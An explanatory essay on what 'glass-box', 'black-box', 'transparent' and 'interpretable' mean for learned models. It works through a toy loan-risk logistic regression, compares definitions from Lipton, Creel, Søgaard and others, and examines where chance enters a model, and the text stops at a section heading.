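# Glass-box and black-box models: what transparency means for machine-learning systems that involve chance

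## Black boxes, glass boxes and the places where chance enters a learned model

A learned model is a function whose parameters a computer sets by fitting them to data, whereas in an ordinary program a person writes them by hand. A glass-box model, which some writers call a white-box model, is a learned model in which people can inspect and understand the parts and how they combine. A black-box model is one whose inner workings people cannot see, or can see but cannot understand. Organisations use both kinds to make predictions about individuals. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) gives credit scores, insurance risk and health status as examples.

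Chance complicates the distinction between glass-box and black-box models. Someone can understand every term of a formula and still be unable to predict what the system built around it will do next, because the system draws a random number before it acts. Meanwhile, a network with millions of parameters that nobody can follow may return exactly the same answer every time it is given the same input.

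### From past loans to a prediction

Take an invented lender who wants to estimate the risk that an applicant will default. The lender records two inputs, m, the number of payments the applicant missed last year, and y, the number of years the applicant has spent in the current job. The model is two lines of arithmetic:

z = −2 + 0.8m − 0.1y

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The first line adds up a score, z. The second applies the logistic function, which maps any score to a number p between 0 and 1 that we can read as the risk of default. For an applicant with two missed payments and four years in the job, z is −2 + 1.6 − 0.4 = −0.8, and p is 0.31. This kind of model is a logistic regression.

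The parameters are −2, 0.8 and −0.1, and in a model this small each is easy to interpret. One more missed payment multiplies the odds of default, p divided by 1 − p, by exp(0.8), or about 2.2. One more year in the job multiplies them by about 0.9. Eight years in the job therefore offset one missed payment. A loan officer can understand this trade-off and dispute it if it seems too harsh or too lenient.

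Training sets the parameters' values. The lender gathers records of old loans, each with m, y and whether the borrower defaulted. A program starts with arbitrary parameters, computes p for every old borrower and adds up a penalty for bad guesses. The usual penalty is −ln(p) for a borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for one who repaid, so a borrower with p = 0.31 adds 1.17 to the total after a default and 0.37 after repayment. The program then adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the total stops falling. The parameters stay fixed after that, and the lender makes a prediction by putting a new applicant's m and y into the formula.

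Nobody at the lender chose 0.8. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) traces the opacity of machine learning to developers' limited influence on how the program solves the problem, which lets the methods find subtle and unintuitive solutions but also tends to leave people unable to follow them. The lender kept most of the influence by allowing only a weighted sum of two inputs. The developer of a large neural network, which passes its inputs through many layers of such sums, fixes the layout and leaves nearly everything else to training.

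### Where the box words come from

The black box began as a sealed container. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) describes an engineer who receives a sealed box with input and output terminals and must deduce what he can about its contents. For example, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong, someone had to decide without opening it whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. The investigator keeps a dated record of what goes in and what comes out, and Ashby concluded that everything anyone can learn from the box is a rearrangement of that record. The box is black only to the investigator, since the people who built the bomb-sight knew what was inside.

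Cybernetics was the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) traces how its practitioners adopted the idea of the black box from electronic engineers in the 1950s and 1960s and extended it as far as representations of the human brain. The opposite term, white box, appears in the preface that Wiener added to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics* (Wiener, 1948). Wiener's white box is an electrical network that someone has built to a definite structural plan to secure a relation between input and output chosen in advance. He warned that both terms were "of not very well determined usage", and their usage is still largely unsettled.

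Wiener described a way to copy a black box using a set of white boxes. An experimenter feeds the same random noise into all of them, multiplies the black box's output by each white box's output, and averages each product over time. The averages give the proportions in which to mix the white boxes so that the mixture behaves like the black box. Wiener added that its internal structure "may be vastly different". So someone can have a perfect working copy of a black box, built entirely from known parts, and still not know how the original works. Anyone who explains a black-box model by fitting a simpler model to its outputs faces the same difficulty.

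Software testers use "glass box" in a different sense. NIST's *White Box Testing*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency, lists clear box, glass box and transparent box testing as names for one method, which checks a program's internal structures rather than its functionality. According to *Glass Box Testing*, from the engineers' professional association IEEE, the tester reads the code, draws a graph of the routes that execution can take, and picks inputs that exercise particular statements, branches or paths. In this sense, a program is a glass box if the tester has access to its code, whether or not the program is easy to understand.

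In machine learning the word has changed meaning again. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) presents an open-source software package from Microsoft with two parts. The first contains "glassbox" models, meaning models designed to be interpretable, such as linear models, lists of rules and generalized additive models (which add up one curve per variable). The second contains "blackbox" techniques for explaining any existing system, however opaque. The code for both parts is open, so the distinction cannot depend on access to code.

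This newer usage is limited because it relies on design, which is a matter of what the maker intended. A model from a family designed to be readable can still have three thousand terms, too many for anyone to follow. A fuller definition has to mention the people trying to follow the model, and researchers disagree about how much those people must be able to do.

### Seeing the code and following the model

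Many definitions of a black box combine two conditions. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (2020) defines it as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer, or known but beyond human understanding. The two conditions call for different remedies. If a lender keeps a simple loan formula secret, the formula is a black box to the applicant, and disclosing it would make it a glass box. Publishing the millions of parameters of a neural network would satisfy any demand for disclosure, but most readers would understand the model no better than before.

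Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling which condition they face. Guidotti and colleagues mention COMPAS, a score for an offender's risk of committing another crime, whose workings the company Northpointe kept as a trade secret. They also report a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least fifty points between the three big American credit bureaus. They conclude that either the bureaus' systems have different and undisclosed biases or the scores are highly arbitrary. Consumers can't tell which explanation is right from their three scores without knowing how the bureaus calculated them.

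The opposite case, full access without understanding, is easier to miss for people used to ordinary programming. *Teaching Machine Learning in K-12 Computing Education* (2021) describes traditional programs as glass boxes, in which a person wrote every step and a learner can pause anywhere to see the value of each variable. A learner can do the same with the program that runs a neural network and watch every multiplication. But examining the weights (the network's parameters) doesn't explain what the network does or how.

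Software testing does not close this gap either. The program for the loan model has no branches, so a single test applicant runs every statement in it. The test would still run without error if training had produced −0.8 instead of 0.8 and the lender were rewarding people for missing payments. Most of what matters about a learned model is in its parameters, and the loan model has only three, so a reader would catch that error at a glance.

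### A boundary without a fixed place

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems that governments use into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. It separates systems only where the technical difference bears on a public value, such as a citizen's ability to contest a decision. A glass-box system learns its rules from data, but the learned logic "remains inspectable", at least by experts, while a black-box system resists meaningful inspection even by experts.

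Their example of a glass box is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, a real system similar to the loan model. It uses a logistic regression, trained on past child-welfare records, to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of abuse or neglect. Auditors can see from its coefficients which variables raise a score. Their example of a black box is Amazon's abandoned tool for screening job applications, which learned from ten years of résumés and marked down applications that referred to women's colleges or women's sports. The bias did not come from any single rule that an auditor could have found and removed.

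Models between these two extremes are harder to classify. Rystrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold "lies on a spectrum" of complexity, and that a linear regression with thousands of variables, or a decision tree with a great many branches, can easily exceed what a person can take in. They class decision trees as glass boxes and random forests as black boxes, but a random forest is a large collection of decision trees whose predictions the software combines. A person can read one tree but not five hundred, and no particular number of trees marks the change from glass box to black box. Hand-written rules have the same problem, since thousands of them can interact in ways that nobody can hold in mind.

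Other authors sort models by family, regardless of size. *A Data-to-Product Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution* (2024) lists decision trees and linear regression as white-box models, deep neural networks and large language models as black-box models, and combinations of the two as "gray-box". This classification is useful for a first guess about an unfamiliar system but is a poor basis for a final judgement. An older meaning of "grey box" fits the facts better. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) recounts Hanson's idea that a scientific theory starts as a black box, becomes a grey box once people understand some of its structure, and ends as a glass box. On this view, a model can move from one category to another without any change to its parameters, because people have learned more about it.

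### A stated probability and a random act

The loan formula has a probabilistic output, meaning that a fixed calculation, with no randomness in it, produces a probability. For m = 2 and y = 4, the formula returns 0.31 every time.

Now suppose the lender wants to learn how risky applicants behave, so it grants some loans at random. The software computes p as before, draws a random number u between 0 and 1, and refuses the loan if u is below p. The applicant with p = 0.31 is refused if u is 0.25 and gets the loan if u is 0.60. Over many repetitions, the software would refuse this applicant about 31% of the time. This is a stochastic system, meaning that chance can lead it to give different outputs for the same input. The number u is its noise variable, the random number that determines the output together with the input. A computer usually generates such numbers from a starting number called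 the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same u and the same decision.

Ashby used a roulette wheel to show that a system's predictability depends on which variable an observer studies. The probability that the next throw is red stays at about a half and is easy to predict, but the colour of the next throw is almost certainly unpredictable. Anyone who calls a system "predictable" therefore needs to specify what an observer can predict about it.

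Ashby also showed that apparent randomness may come from a variable that nobody recorded. Suppose an experimenter releases a 40-centimetre pendulum at 30° and notes its angle every quarter of a second. It moves from 30° to 10°, then from 10° to −24°. But when the experimenter releases it at 10°, it is at 3° a quarter of a second later. The same angle has led to two different results because the pendulum was already moving the first time it was at 10°, and recording its speed as well as its angle removes the contradiction. Ashby thought an experimenter faced with such a box could either look for the missing variable or give up on single steps and study averages. Similarly, an auditor of the lender's lottery can check every decision exactly if there is a log of u for each applicant. Otherwise, the auditor needs enough similar applicants to see whether close to 31% are refused.

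The lottery system is fully readable, with a one-line formula and a one-line refusal rule. Even so, nobody can predict its next decision from the application form.

Drawing lots is only one way for chance to get in. It can enter a learned model in four places:

1. The outcomes being predicted: if the loan formula is accurate, about 31 in every 100 applicants like this one will default, and nothing in the formula picks out which.
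2. Training: many procedures fit a model to random selections of the data, as in bagging, which averages models fitted to random resamples and which Nori and colleagues use even in their own glass-box model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, so a second run can end with different parameters.
3. The choice of output: the lender's software draws u, and the software around a language model commonly draws the next piece of text from probabilities that the model has computed.
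4. Execution on hardware: computers round their results, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit in standard arithmetic, and a machine that splits a long sum among many processors may add the parts in a different order on each run.

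## Deciding which kind of transparency is being claimed

Whether any of these four kinds of chance undermines a claim of transparency depends on what the claim means. If the lender tells a regulator that its loan model is transparent, it could mean that an official can redo the sums by hand, that every number in the formula has a meaning, that training always arrives at the same three parameters, or just that the formula is on a website. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers often called their models interpretable without defining the word. He concluded that such a claim needs a specific definition to be meaningful.

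Transparency has many definitions. Most of them can be turned into a pass-or-fail test, and even the small loan model fails at least one of these tests.

### The whole model, its parts and its training

Lipton looks for transparency at three levels, and simulatability concerns the whole model. It requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation leading to the prediction in reasonable time. The loan model passes because its prediction takes only a few sums and one exponential on a calculator. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but people's limited capacity for this work limits how much they can disagree about it.

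A bigger difficulty is deciding whether the person must work through the whole model or only a single prediction. A decision tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on every route has more than a million endpoints, but a single prediction needs only twenty answers. Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work needed for a single prediction.

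In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel doubts that following single predictions shows much. One route through a program may be easy to trace only because it is short, like the route that immediately produces an error message, and that doesn't make the whole program transparent. Requiring a person to trace every route doesn't help much either, because they need to know how the parts fit together to be sure that none is missing. This objection applies to the million-endpoint tree but not to the loan model, which uses one formula for every applicant. A vendor who walks a customer through one worked example has shown very little about the rest of the model.

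Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an explanation that a person finds intuitive. The loan model passes this test too. Even its −2 has a meaning, as the score of someone with no missed payments and no time in the job, whose risk comes out at 12%. The model would fail if the lender replaced m with a statistical blend of forty account fields, because nobody could say what the 0.8 measured, even though the formula would look just as simple.

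Lipton warns against relying too heavily on such meanings. A model may link vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether it also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. The −0.1 could change in the same way. People who have been in a job for a long time tend to be older, so if the lender added age as an input, the parameter for y could shrink to zero or change sign. The parameter describes only how a year in the job affects this formula's output, not how it affects a borrower.

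Lipton's remaining level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For the loan model, the total penalty is a convex function of the three parameters, shaped like a bowl with no second hollow, so the program ends at the same lowest point wherever it starts. This guarantee fails in rare cases, such as when a cut-off on the score separates every past defaulter from every past repayer. The total would then keep falling as the parameters grew and never reach a minimum. Real loan records are too messy to separate so cleanly. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning had no comparable guarantee, and that nobody could promise in advance that its methods would work on a new problem.

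A model can be transparent at one of these levels but not another. If the loan model had 3,000 inputs instead of two, each parameter would still have the same kind of meaning and training would still have one solution. The model would be decomposable but not simulatable, because a single prediction would take a person more than eight hours at ten seconds per multiplication. A tiny neural network in which m and y feed three intermediate units, which then feed the output, can be simulatable without being decomposable. It has thirteen parameters, so anyone with a calculator can work through it in minutes, but the intermediate units may stand for nothing the lender could name.

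So Lipton rejects the common ranking of linear models above deep networks. He also points out that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy, and with those inputs they are no longer decomposable.

### A particular person on a particular day

Lipton's tests assume a competent reader who has access to the model. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines opacity relative to a person. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that matters for relying on the result. It is essentially opaque to that person if human nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements.

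By this definition, the loan model can be opaque to an applicant on Monday and transparent on Tuesday if the lender posts the formula overnight. It is not essentially opaque to anyone who can use a calculator. Deciding which elements matter is hard. In Humphreys's example of a mathematical proof, one reader treats a step as part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to mention. A loan officer may know both lines of the formula but not that the training records cover only people who got a loan, and so include no outcomes for applicants the lender turned away. If relying on the figure of 0.31 requires knowing that, the model is opaque to the officer too. Read strictly, the definition makes transparency very hard for anyone to achieve.

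Humphreys had scientific simulations in mind, which he thought were too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. Creel replies that the obstacle is length rather than speed. Even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, but a programmer can read the log afterwards. Checking a long computation line by line could take more than a lifetime, and someone who finished might still not see how the steps work together.

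Burrell starts from the causes of opacity. As Facchini and Termine summarise the analysis in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, opacity can come from deliberate secrecy by a company or state, from technical illiteracy, or from the way algorithms operate at the scale of their application. Creel quotes Burrell on the mismatch between high-dimensional optimisation and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

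The matching test is to find out what stops a given person from following the model. Publishing a model removes secrecy but doesn't help if the model is too large to follow. If the obstacle is lack of skill, a simpler presentation can help: an applicant who has the loan formula but doesn't understand the exponential function could use a printed table of the risk for each combination of m and y. Burrell's scheme is therefore practical for a regulator, who can use it to recognize when a company blames complexity but is actually withholding a short formula.

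### The rules, the code and one occasion of use

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill, and asks what a knowledgeable user can still fail to know about a system. She distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules the system uses to turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual data and hardware. She argues that a system can have any one of these without the others.

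The loan model has functional transparency because its two lines are the rules. Its structural transparency depends on a program that nobody has yet described. Suppose the code drops the fraction from y, so that 3.9 years in the job counts as 3. For an applicant with two missed payments, the published formula gives a risk of 0.31 and the program gives 0.33, and studying the formula would not reveal why. Creel reports a similar real case, in which scientists on the Dark Energy Survey computed the same model with two standard cosmology packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that the field had not known about.

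Run transparency can fail even when the code is right. In Creel's hardware example, cosmic rays flip stored bits in a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt the data. At the lender, the more likely fault is a credit file that includes two missed payments by someone else with the same name. For the lender's lottery, run transparency also requires the logged value of u.

Older software can fail these tests even without machine learning. Climate models are built up piece by piece, and Creel describes how programmers patch them with local fixes that have no theoretical basis and only keep the model working. These patches can change the algorithm itself. A neural network has the opposite problem. An engineer who traces every unit in a small network knows how the code produces the answer but can't say why the answer is right without further analysis, so the network lacks functional transparency.

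The term "algorithmic transparency" is ambiguous. Lipton uses it for transparency about the learning procedure. Creel's functional transparency, which other writers also call algorithmic, covers both that procedure and the procedure the model learned. A vendor who advertises "algorithmic transparency" may mean that training has a mathematical guarantee, or that experts understand the trained model. The network just described could have a well-understood training procedure even if its engineers don't understand the network itself.

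### How the parameters arose and why the output came out

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, splits Creel's functional category into inference-opacity and training-opacity. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a particular output for a particular input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters came from its training data. He compares a doctor who justifies a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the x-ray that looks like a tumour with one who says that the patient's symptoms match those of past patients who had the disease.

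An expert can explain any output of the loan model by saying how much each input added to the score or took off it. The origin of the parameters takes more work to explain. When the total penalty reaches its lowest point, three equalities hold across the old loan records:

sum of p over all borrowers = number of defaulters

sum of m × p over all borrowers = sum of m over the defaulters

sum of y × p over all borrowers = sum of y over the defaulters

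Three equations fix three parameters. The program has to search for the solution because the expert cannot solve the equations on paper in one step, but the expert can state exactly which totals in the data determined the value 0.8. The loan model passes both of Søgaard's tests.

A large model can be inference-opaque without being training-opaque. Søgaard enlarges models that people generally find readable and shows that size alone produces inference opacity. One of these is Naive Bayes, a classifier that can set its parameters by counting, for example, how often each word occurs in favourable and unfavourable film reviews. However many parameters it has, an expert can recover any one of them with another count, so it is not training-opaque. "These eight words outweigh these four" is a crude explanation of why the model classed a review as favourable, but nobody can hold the evidence in mind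 when eight thousand words outweigh four thousand.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with decomposability. Every parameter in the loan model with 3,000 inputs has a meaning, but by Søgaard's argument, an expert may be unable to say why an applicant scored 0.31 if hundreds of small effects produced the score. Anyone who has to justify individual decisions should care more about whether a score can be explained than about whether each parameter has a meaning.

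In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) call an approach transparent if its designer can describe and motivate the steps that extract parameters from data and produce outputs from new cases. Model transparency means someone can write the model's structure mathematically. Design transparency means there is a reason for each component. Algorithmic transparency covers the learning procedure and whether a repeat run reproduces its solution.

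A neural network has model transparency by this standard, since its structure can be written as equations. The same network is opaque for Søgaard, and the two views are compatible because someone can write down a function without knowing why it gives its answers. Roscher and colleagues do criticize networks for lacking design transparency when designers choose the number and size of the layers by rule of thumb, as they often do. They also note that the result of training is hard to reproduce, because training can settle in any of several local minima.

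The loan model has model transparency, and it has algorithmic transparency as long as the program runs until it reaches the minimum of the loss. Roscher and colleagues list stopping early among the shortcuts that can undermine this. The model is weakest on design transparency, which depends on whether the lender can explain why the formula uses years in the current job rather than income or savings, and why the tenth year counts for as much as the first. If the lender can say only that those columns happened to be in the database, the model fails this test even though it has just three parameters.

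### Readers from the field

These definitions largely leave open what the numbers refer to. In *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, Leblanc (2023) follows Rudin, a prominent advocate of readable models, in treating interpretability as specific to a domain. For him, a model is interpretable to the degree that a given person, the "judge", can understand its decision process from the model alone. A model is easier to understand if it has few inputs and few non-zero parameters, if its predicted risk only ever rises with a given variable, or if it uses a complicated relation that the field already knows well, such as one of Newton's laws.

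The domain affects how much a judge can learn from a formula. If the loan formula kept its arithmetic but m and y were the brightness of two pixels in a photograph, the sums would be as short as before, but a judge would learn almost nothing from them. Leblanc makes the same distinction, counting annual income and postal code as meaningful features but not single pixels. With its original inputs, the loan model should satisfy a judge who works in lending.

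Leblanc accepts that this makes interpretability a matter of opinion, and that two judges can disagree about the same model. This is a problem for a regulator, who wants an answer that doesn't depend on whom the lender invites to judge. But the alternatives also depend on the judge's opinion, though less openly, because they use words like "reasonable" and "intuitive".

### Publishing things

Transparency can also mean disclosure, which doesn't require anyone to follow the model's calculation. In *A Multistakeholder Approach Towards Evaluating AI Transparency Mechanisms*, Lucic, Srikumar and colleagues (2021) distinguish behaviour-based transparency, or insight into how a model makes its decisions, from process-based transparency, or insight into how people built it and use it. Process-based transparency covers the model's intended use, where the data came from, how the team divided it for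 training and testing, who is responsible for monitoring, and what the evaluation measured. They argue that an executive deciding whether to adopt a model across a company may get more from a document covering these points than from a breakdown of five individual predictions.

A lender that publishes only its formula provides behaviour-based transparency but not process-based transparency. The public would not know which years the training loans came from or how the model performed on borrowers outside the training data. A developer who publishes a neural network with full documentation provides process-based transparency, but outsiders still cannot follow how the model works.

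*Seeing without knowing* criticises the assumption that people who can see a system can also know how it works and govern it. Facchini and Termine describe how people can see training data without understanding it. Developers often convert raw records into numbers the training procedure can use, and the conversion is usually irreversible. A company could publish every row of the converted data without telling an outsider anything about the people in it.

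Disclosure comes before most other tests. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, treat access, openness, documentation and reproducibility as separate from whether anyone can follow a model's mechanism. They add that nobody can interpret an inaccessible model, however simple it is.

### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

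Much of the confusion in this field arises because many people use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. Lipton puts everything under "interpretability" and divides it into transparency and post hoc interpretation, in which a separate method produces an account of the model after training. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin contrasts the interpretability of models with the explanation of black boxes. She regards the word "explanation" as misleading, and uses it there to mean understanding how a model works, as opposed to how the world works. Leblanc follows the same division, in which a person interprets a model by reading it, whereas explainability methods produce a simplified account of a model the person could not read.

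Gambhir and colleagues use the words differently. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability concerns its scientific content, meaning whether a person can connect parts of the model with existing knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravity would be equally interpretable if the gravitational constant had another value, because its structure would be the same. Astrophysicists describe the density of dark matter haloes with simple curves whose parameters they understand, but they cannot say why the curves have that shape, so the curves are interpretable but not fully explainable. In this scheme, a model cannot be explainable without being interpretable, since a physicist has to identify some component or behaviour of the model before linking it to existing knowledge.

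They also think that learned models differ from classical ones only in size. A deep network is deterministic code that anyone with access can inspect, so it is "technically" interpretable. They compare it to a pseudo-random number generator, whose next output a person could predict in principle but not in practice.

Roscher and colleagues similarly think that an explanation requires domain knowledge, and that an algorithm usually can't produce an explanation on its own. Lucic and colleagues define explainability as translating what people know about a model into a form that a particular person can understand. Even a readable model needs this translation, because someone must decide how to present it.

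Leblanc sees little need to ask whether the loan model is explainable, because a loan officer can read it directly, although he thinks readable models also benefit from explanation methods. For Gambhir and colleagues, the model is explainable only if the lender can connect the 0.8 to something people know about why borrowers default. If training had produced −0.8, the formula would be just as interpretable, but its content would make no sense. For Lucic and colleagues, the answer depends on what the lender gives the applicant. A buyer learns almost nothing about a product from the word "explainable" alone, and so has reason to ask which of these meanings the seller intended.

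### Whether the word is worth keeping

A sceptic can use this disagreement to argue against the whole enterprise. If "interpretable", "transparent" and related terms have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, they are of little use for solving the problems that made people ask for interpretability. Those problems can usually be named directly, such as failure in use or discrimination against a minority, and people may be able to check for them without settling what makes a model interpretable.

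Leblanc concedes that reading a model can't certify it as fair, because harmless-looking variables may carry information about sensitive ones through relationships nobody has identified. Years in the current job could stand in for sex if women in the lender's area more often leave work to care for children. Reading the −0.1 in the model wouldn't reveal this, but counting refusals among men and women would. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. But being able to read the model doesn't stop borrowers from improving their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before, which does nothing for their ability to repay.

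Lipton agrees that the term is ill-defined, and says that claims about it can be quasi-scientific. He proposes making each claim specific. Others reply to the sceptic that a word can have a definite meaning each time it is used, even if that meaning varies. Facchini and Termine hold that what people mean by "opaque" depends on their purposes, background knowledge and abilities. Researchers who study human vision regard deep networks as more transparent than systems of rules, because a network also shows how something built like a brain could do the job. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree and a deep network equally opaque, since neither contains the mechanism. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly holds that opacity in medicine is a problem so far as it may undermine efforts to make sure that a model works beyond the setting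 of its training data or to help clinicians make good decisions with it.

This reply seems right about the word, but it has a consequence that its supporters tend not to mention. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that writers use "transparent" sometimes for a property of a system and sometimes for the situation of the people who deal with it. If the second use is the basic one, "this model is transparent" is incomplete until someone specifies to whom and for what purpose. A seller can choose whichever answer suits the product. "Transparent to our engineers, for finding bugs" may be true, but it is no use to an applicant whom the lender has refused.

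The biologist's complaint also needs separate handling, because it concerns the disease more than the decision tree, and reading the tree more closely would not resolve it. Facchini and Termine call this problem link opacity, a lack of information in the model about the phenomenon it represents.

The sceptic is right that some questions, such as the one about refusals of women, need a direct measurement rather than a theory of transparency. Other questions need somebody to follow the model. For example, an official who has to spot a reversed sign before the first bad decision cannot wait for the statistics to build up. The regulator who received the lender's letter can look for its claim in the left-hand column of the table below, check that the second column names the right people, and ask for the test in the last column.

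| Definition | Who must understand | What they must understand | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (Lipton) | A person with the inputs and parameters | The whole calculation | Give the person a new input and a time limit, and compare the answer with the model's |
| Decomposability (Lipton) | A reader who knows what the inputs are | Each input, parameter and calculation | Pick parts at random and ask what each one means |
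| Algorithmic transparency (Lipton) | A specialist in training methods | The behaviour of the training procedure | Ask for a proof that training has one solution, then retrain and compare the parameters |
| Absence of epistemic opacity (Humphreys) | A named person at a stated time | Every element that matters for relying on the result | Agree a list of those elements and question the person on each |
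| Absence of secrecy, illiteracy and excessive scale (Burrell) | The person who is unable to follow the model | Whatever the obstacle is hiding | Supply the formula, then the training to read it, and see whether the difficulty remains |
| Functional transparency (Creel) | Skilled makers and users | The rules that turn inputs into outputs | Ask for the rules and use them to predict new outputs |
| Structural transparency (Creel) | Skilled makers and users | How the code carries out the rules | Ask for a map of the code, and compare its outputs with those of an independent program |
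| Run transparency (Creel) | Skilled makers and users | What happened on one occasion | Rebuild a past decision from the logged data, hardware and random numbers |
| Absence of inference opacity (Søgaard) | Experts who inspect the model | Why an input leads to an output | Ask for the reasons behind a sample of outputs, including complicated ones |
| Absence of training opacity (Søgaard) | Experts who inspect the model | How the data produced the parameters | Pick a parameter and ask which facts in the data fixed its value |
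| Model, design and algorithmic transparency (Roscher and colleagues) | The designer | The structure, the choice of components and the route to the solution | Ask for the equations, a reason for each choice and a repeat run |
| Domain-specific interpretability (Leblanc, after Rudin) | A judge from the field | The decision process, from the model alone | Show the model to several judges without explanatory tools and compare their accounts |
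| Process-based transparency (Lucic and colleagues) | Anyone with a stake in the system | How people built, tested and monitor it | Check the published documents against what that person needs to know |
| Explainability in physics (Gambhir and colleagues) | A scientist in the subject | How the model's parts relate to existing knowledge | Ask which known principle or finding accounts for each part |

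## Finding where the randomness enters and what it hides

A system can be stochastic even when people understand every variable in it. The lender's lottery, for example, simply refuses a loan when u falls below p. But an outsider who knows only the probabilities cannot tell how the software turns a draw into a decision, and when chance enters during training, even experts may be unable to trace where the parameters came from.

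### Adding one property to a readable model

Søgaard picks out five of the properties that people have blamed for the opacity of deep networks. The networks are large, work with continuous values, are nonlinear, rely on internal variables with no defined meaning, and learn from small random batches of data in a particular order. He asks which of these is enough by itself to cause inference opacity, where experts can't say why an input leads to an output, or training opacity, where they can't say how the data produced the parameters.

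Søgaard starts with a model that people already find readable, such as a small decision tree or a small Naive Bayes classifier, adds one property, and asks whether experts can still follow the result. Removing a property from a network would be a poor test. If the network is hard to read for several reasons, removing one of them won't make it easy to read, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the property was never a problem.

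Size is enough for inference opacity but not for training opacity, as his film-review classifier with thousands of relevant words showed.

Continuous values are not a problem in either respect. A small Naive Bayes model already calculates with probabilities, and a decision tree that tests whether someone is above a certain height and older than 15 is easy to use.

A nonlinear model can be transparent too. One of Søgaard's trees puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class, and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. No weighted sum of colour and shape can do that, but the rule is simple enough for a child to apply. He also chains two threshold rules of the kind that networks use, which reduce to three cases: the output is x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30.

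Søgaard uses an example from physics to argue that internal variables need not make a model opaque. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is itself volume times density, yet nobody finds momentum opaque for that reason. This is his least convincing result, because mass has a name and a use outside the calculation, while the intermediate units of a small network may have neither. An expert could trace every sum in such a network and still have no reason to give a refused applicant.

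Training in small batches causes training opacity. The counts behind Naive Bayes are the same whatever order the examples come in, but a network adjusts its weights after each batch, so the final weights can depend on the order of the batches. Søgaard holds that even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if it was trained on thousands of examples in a random order that nobody stored. He makes an exception for procedures guaranteed to give the same result in any order, such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time. The loan model has a similar guarantee as long as its training reaches the minimum.

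Søgaard uses a thought experiment to show that a network's training history has no bearing on its inference opacity. A network's starting weights are random, so there is a tiny chance that they will exactly match those of some trained network. The two networks would be identical, and so equally hard to read, even though only one had been trained.

One objection is that real networks have all five properties at once, and that people can't understand them because of the combination. Søgaard replies that he has found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque, however it was trained, and he conjectures that none exists. He concedes that he can't prove size is the only cause, because he would have to examine every other possible cause.

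### Adding a random draw to the loan model

Søgaard did not test random output as a possible source of opacity, but his method applies to it. If we add the lottery to the three-parameter loan model, an expert can still explain a risk of 0.31 from the inputs, and can explain a refusal by also citing the lottery's draw, u = 0.25. The lottery adds one variable and one comparison to the software, and both are easy to follow.

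If nobody logged u, the expert can still explain why the system refuses 31% of such applicants, but not why it refused this one. Søgaard's definition requires only an explanation of why an input leads to an output "in general", so by his standard the lottery is not inference-opaque even without the log. But a refused applicant would reasonably want an explanation of their own refusal.

The lottery doesn't cause training opacity either, because the draws happen after the parameters are fixed. If the lender later retrains on the loans the lottery granted, the draws will have helped choose the training data. An expert could still show how the new parameters follow from the new records, but would need the log to explain why the records include those borrowers.

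| Property added to a small readable model | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Large size | Yes | No |
| Continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Internal variables without a defined meaning | No | No |
| Training that depends on the order of the data | No | Yes |
| Random output (not one of Søgaard's five) | No | No |

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), which is about the international politics of AI, holds that models are more opaque because they generate outputs by sampling. It mentions models that mistook huskies for wolves because the photographs had snow in the background, but this doesn't support the claim, because a classifier with no random draw can make that mistake every time.

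Randomness is more of an obstacle for an outsider who can't see the formula. If a system is deterministic, one query shows what it does with a given applicant. With the lottery, one query shows only a single approval or refusal, and the outsider would need about 2,000 repeated queries to estimate the 31% probability to within two percentage points either way. Randomness therefore makes a black box slower to investigate from outside, but someone with access can still read the rule.

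### Moving all the chance into one variable

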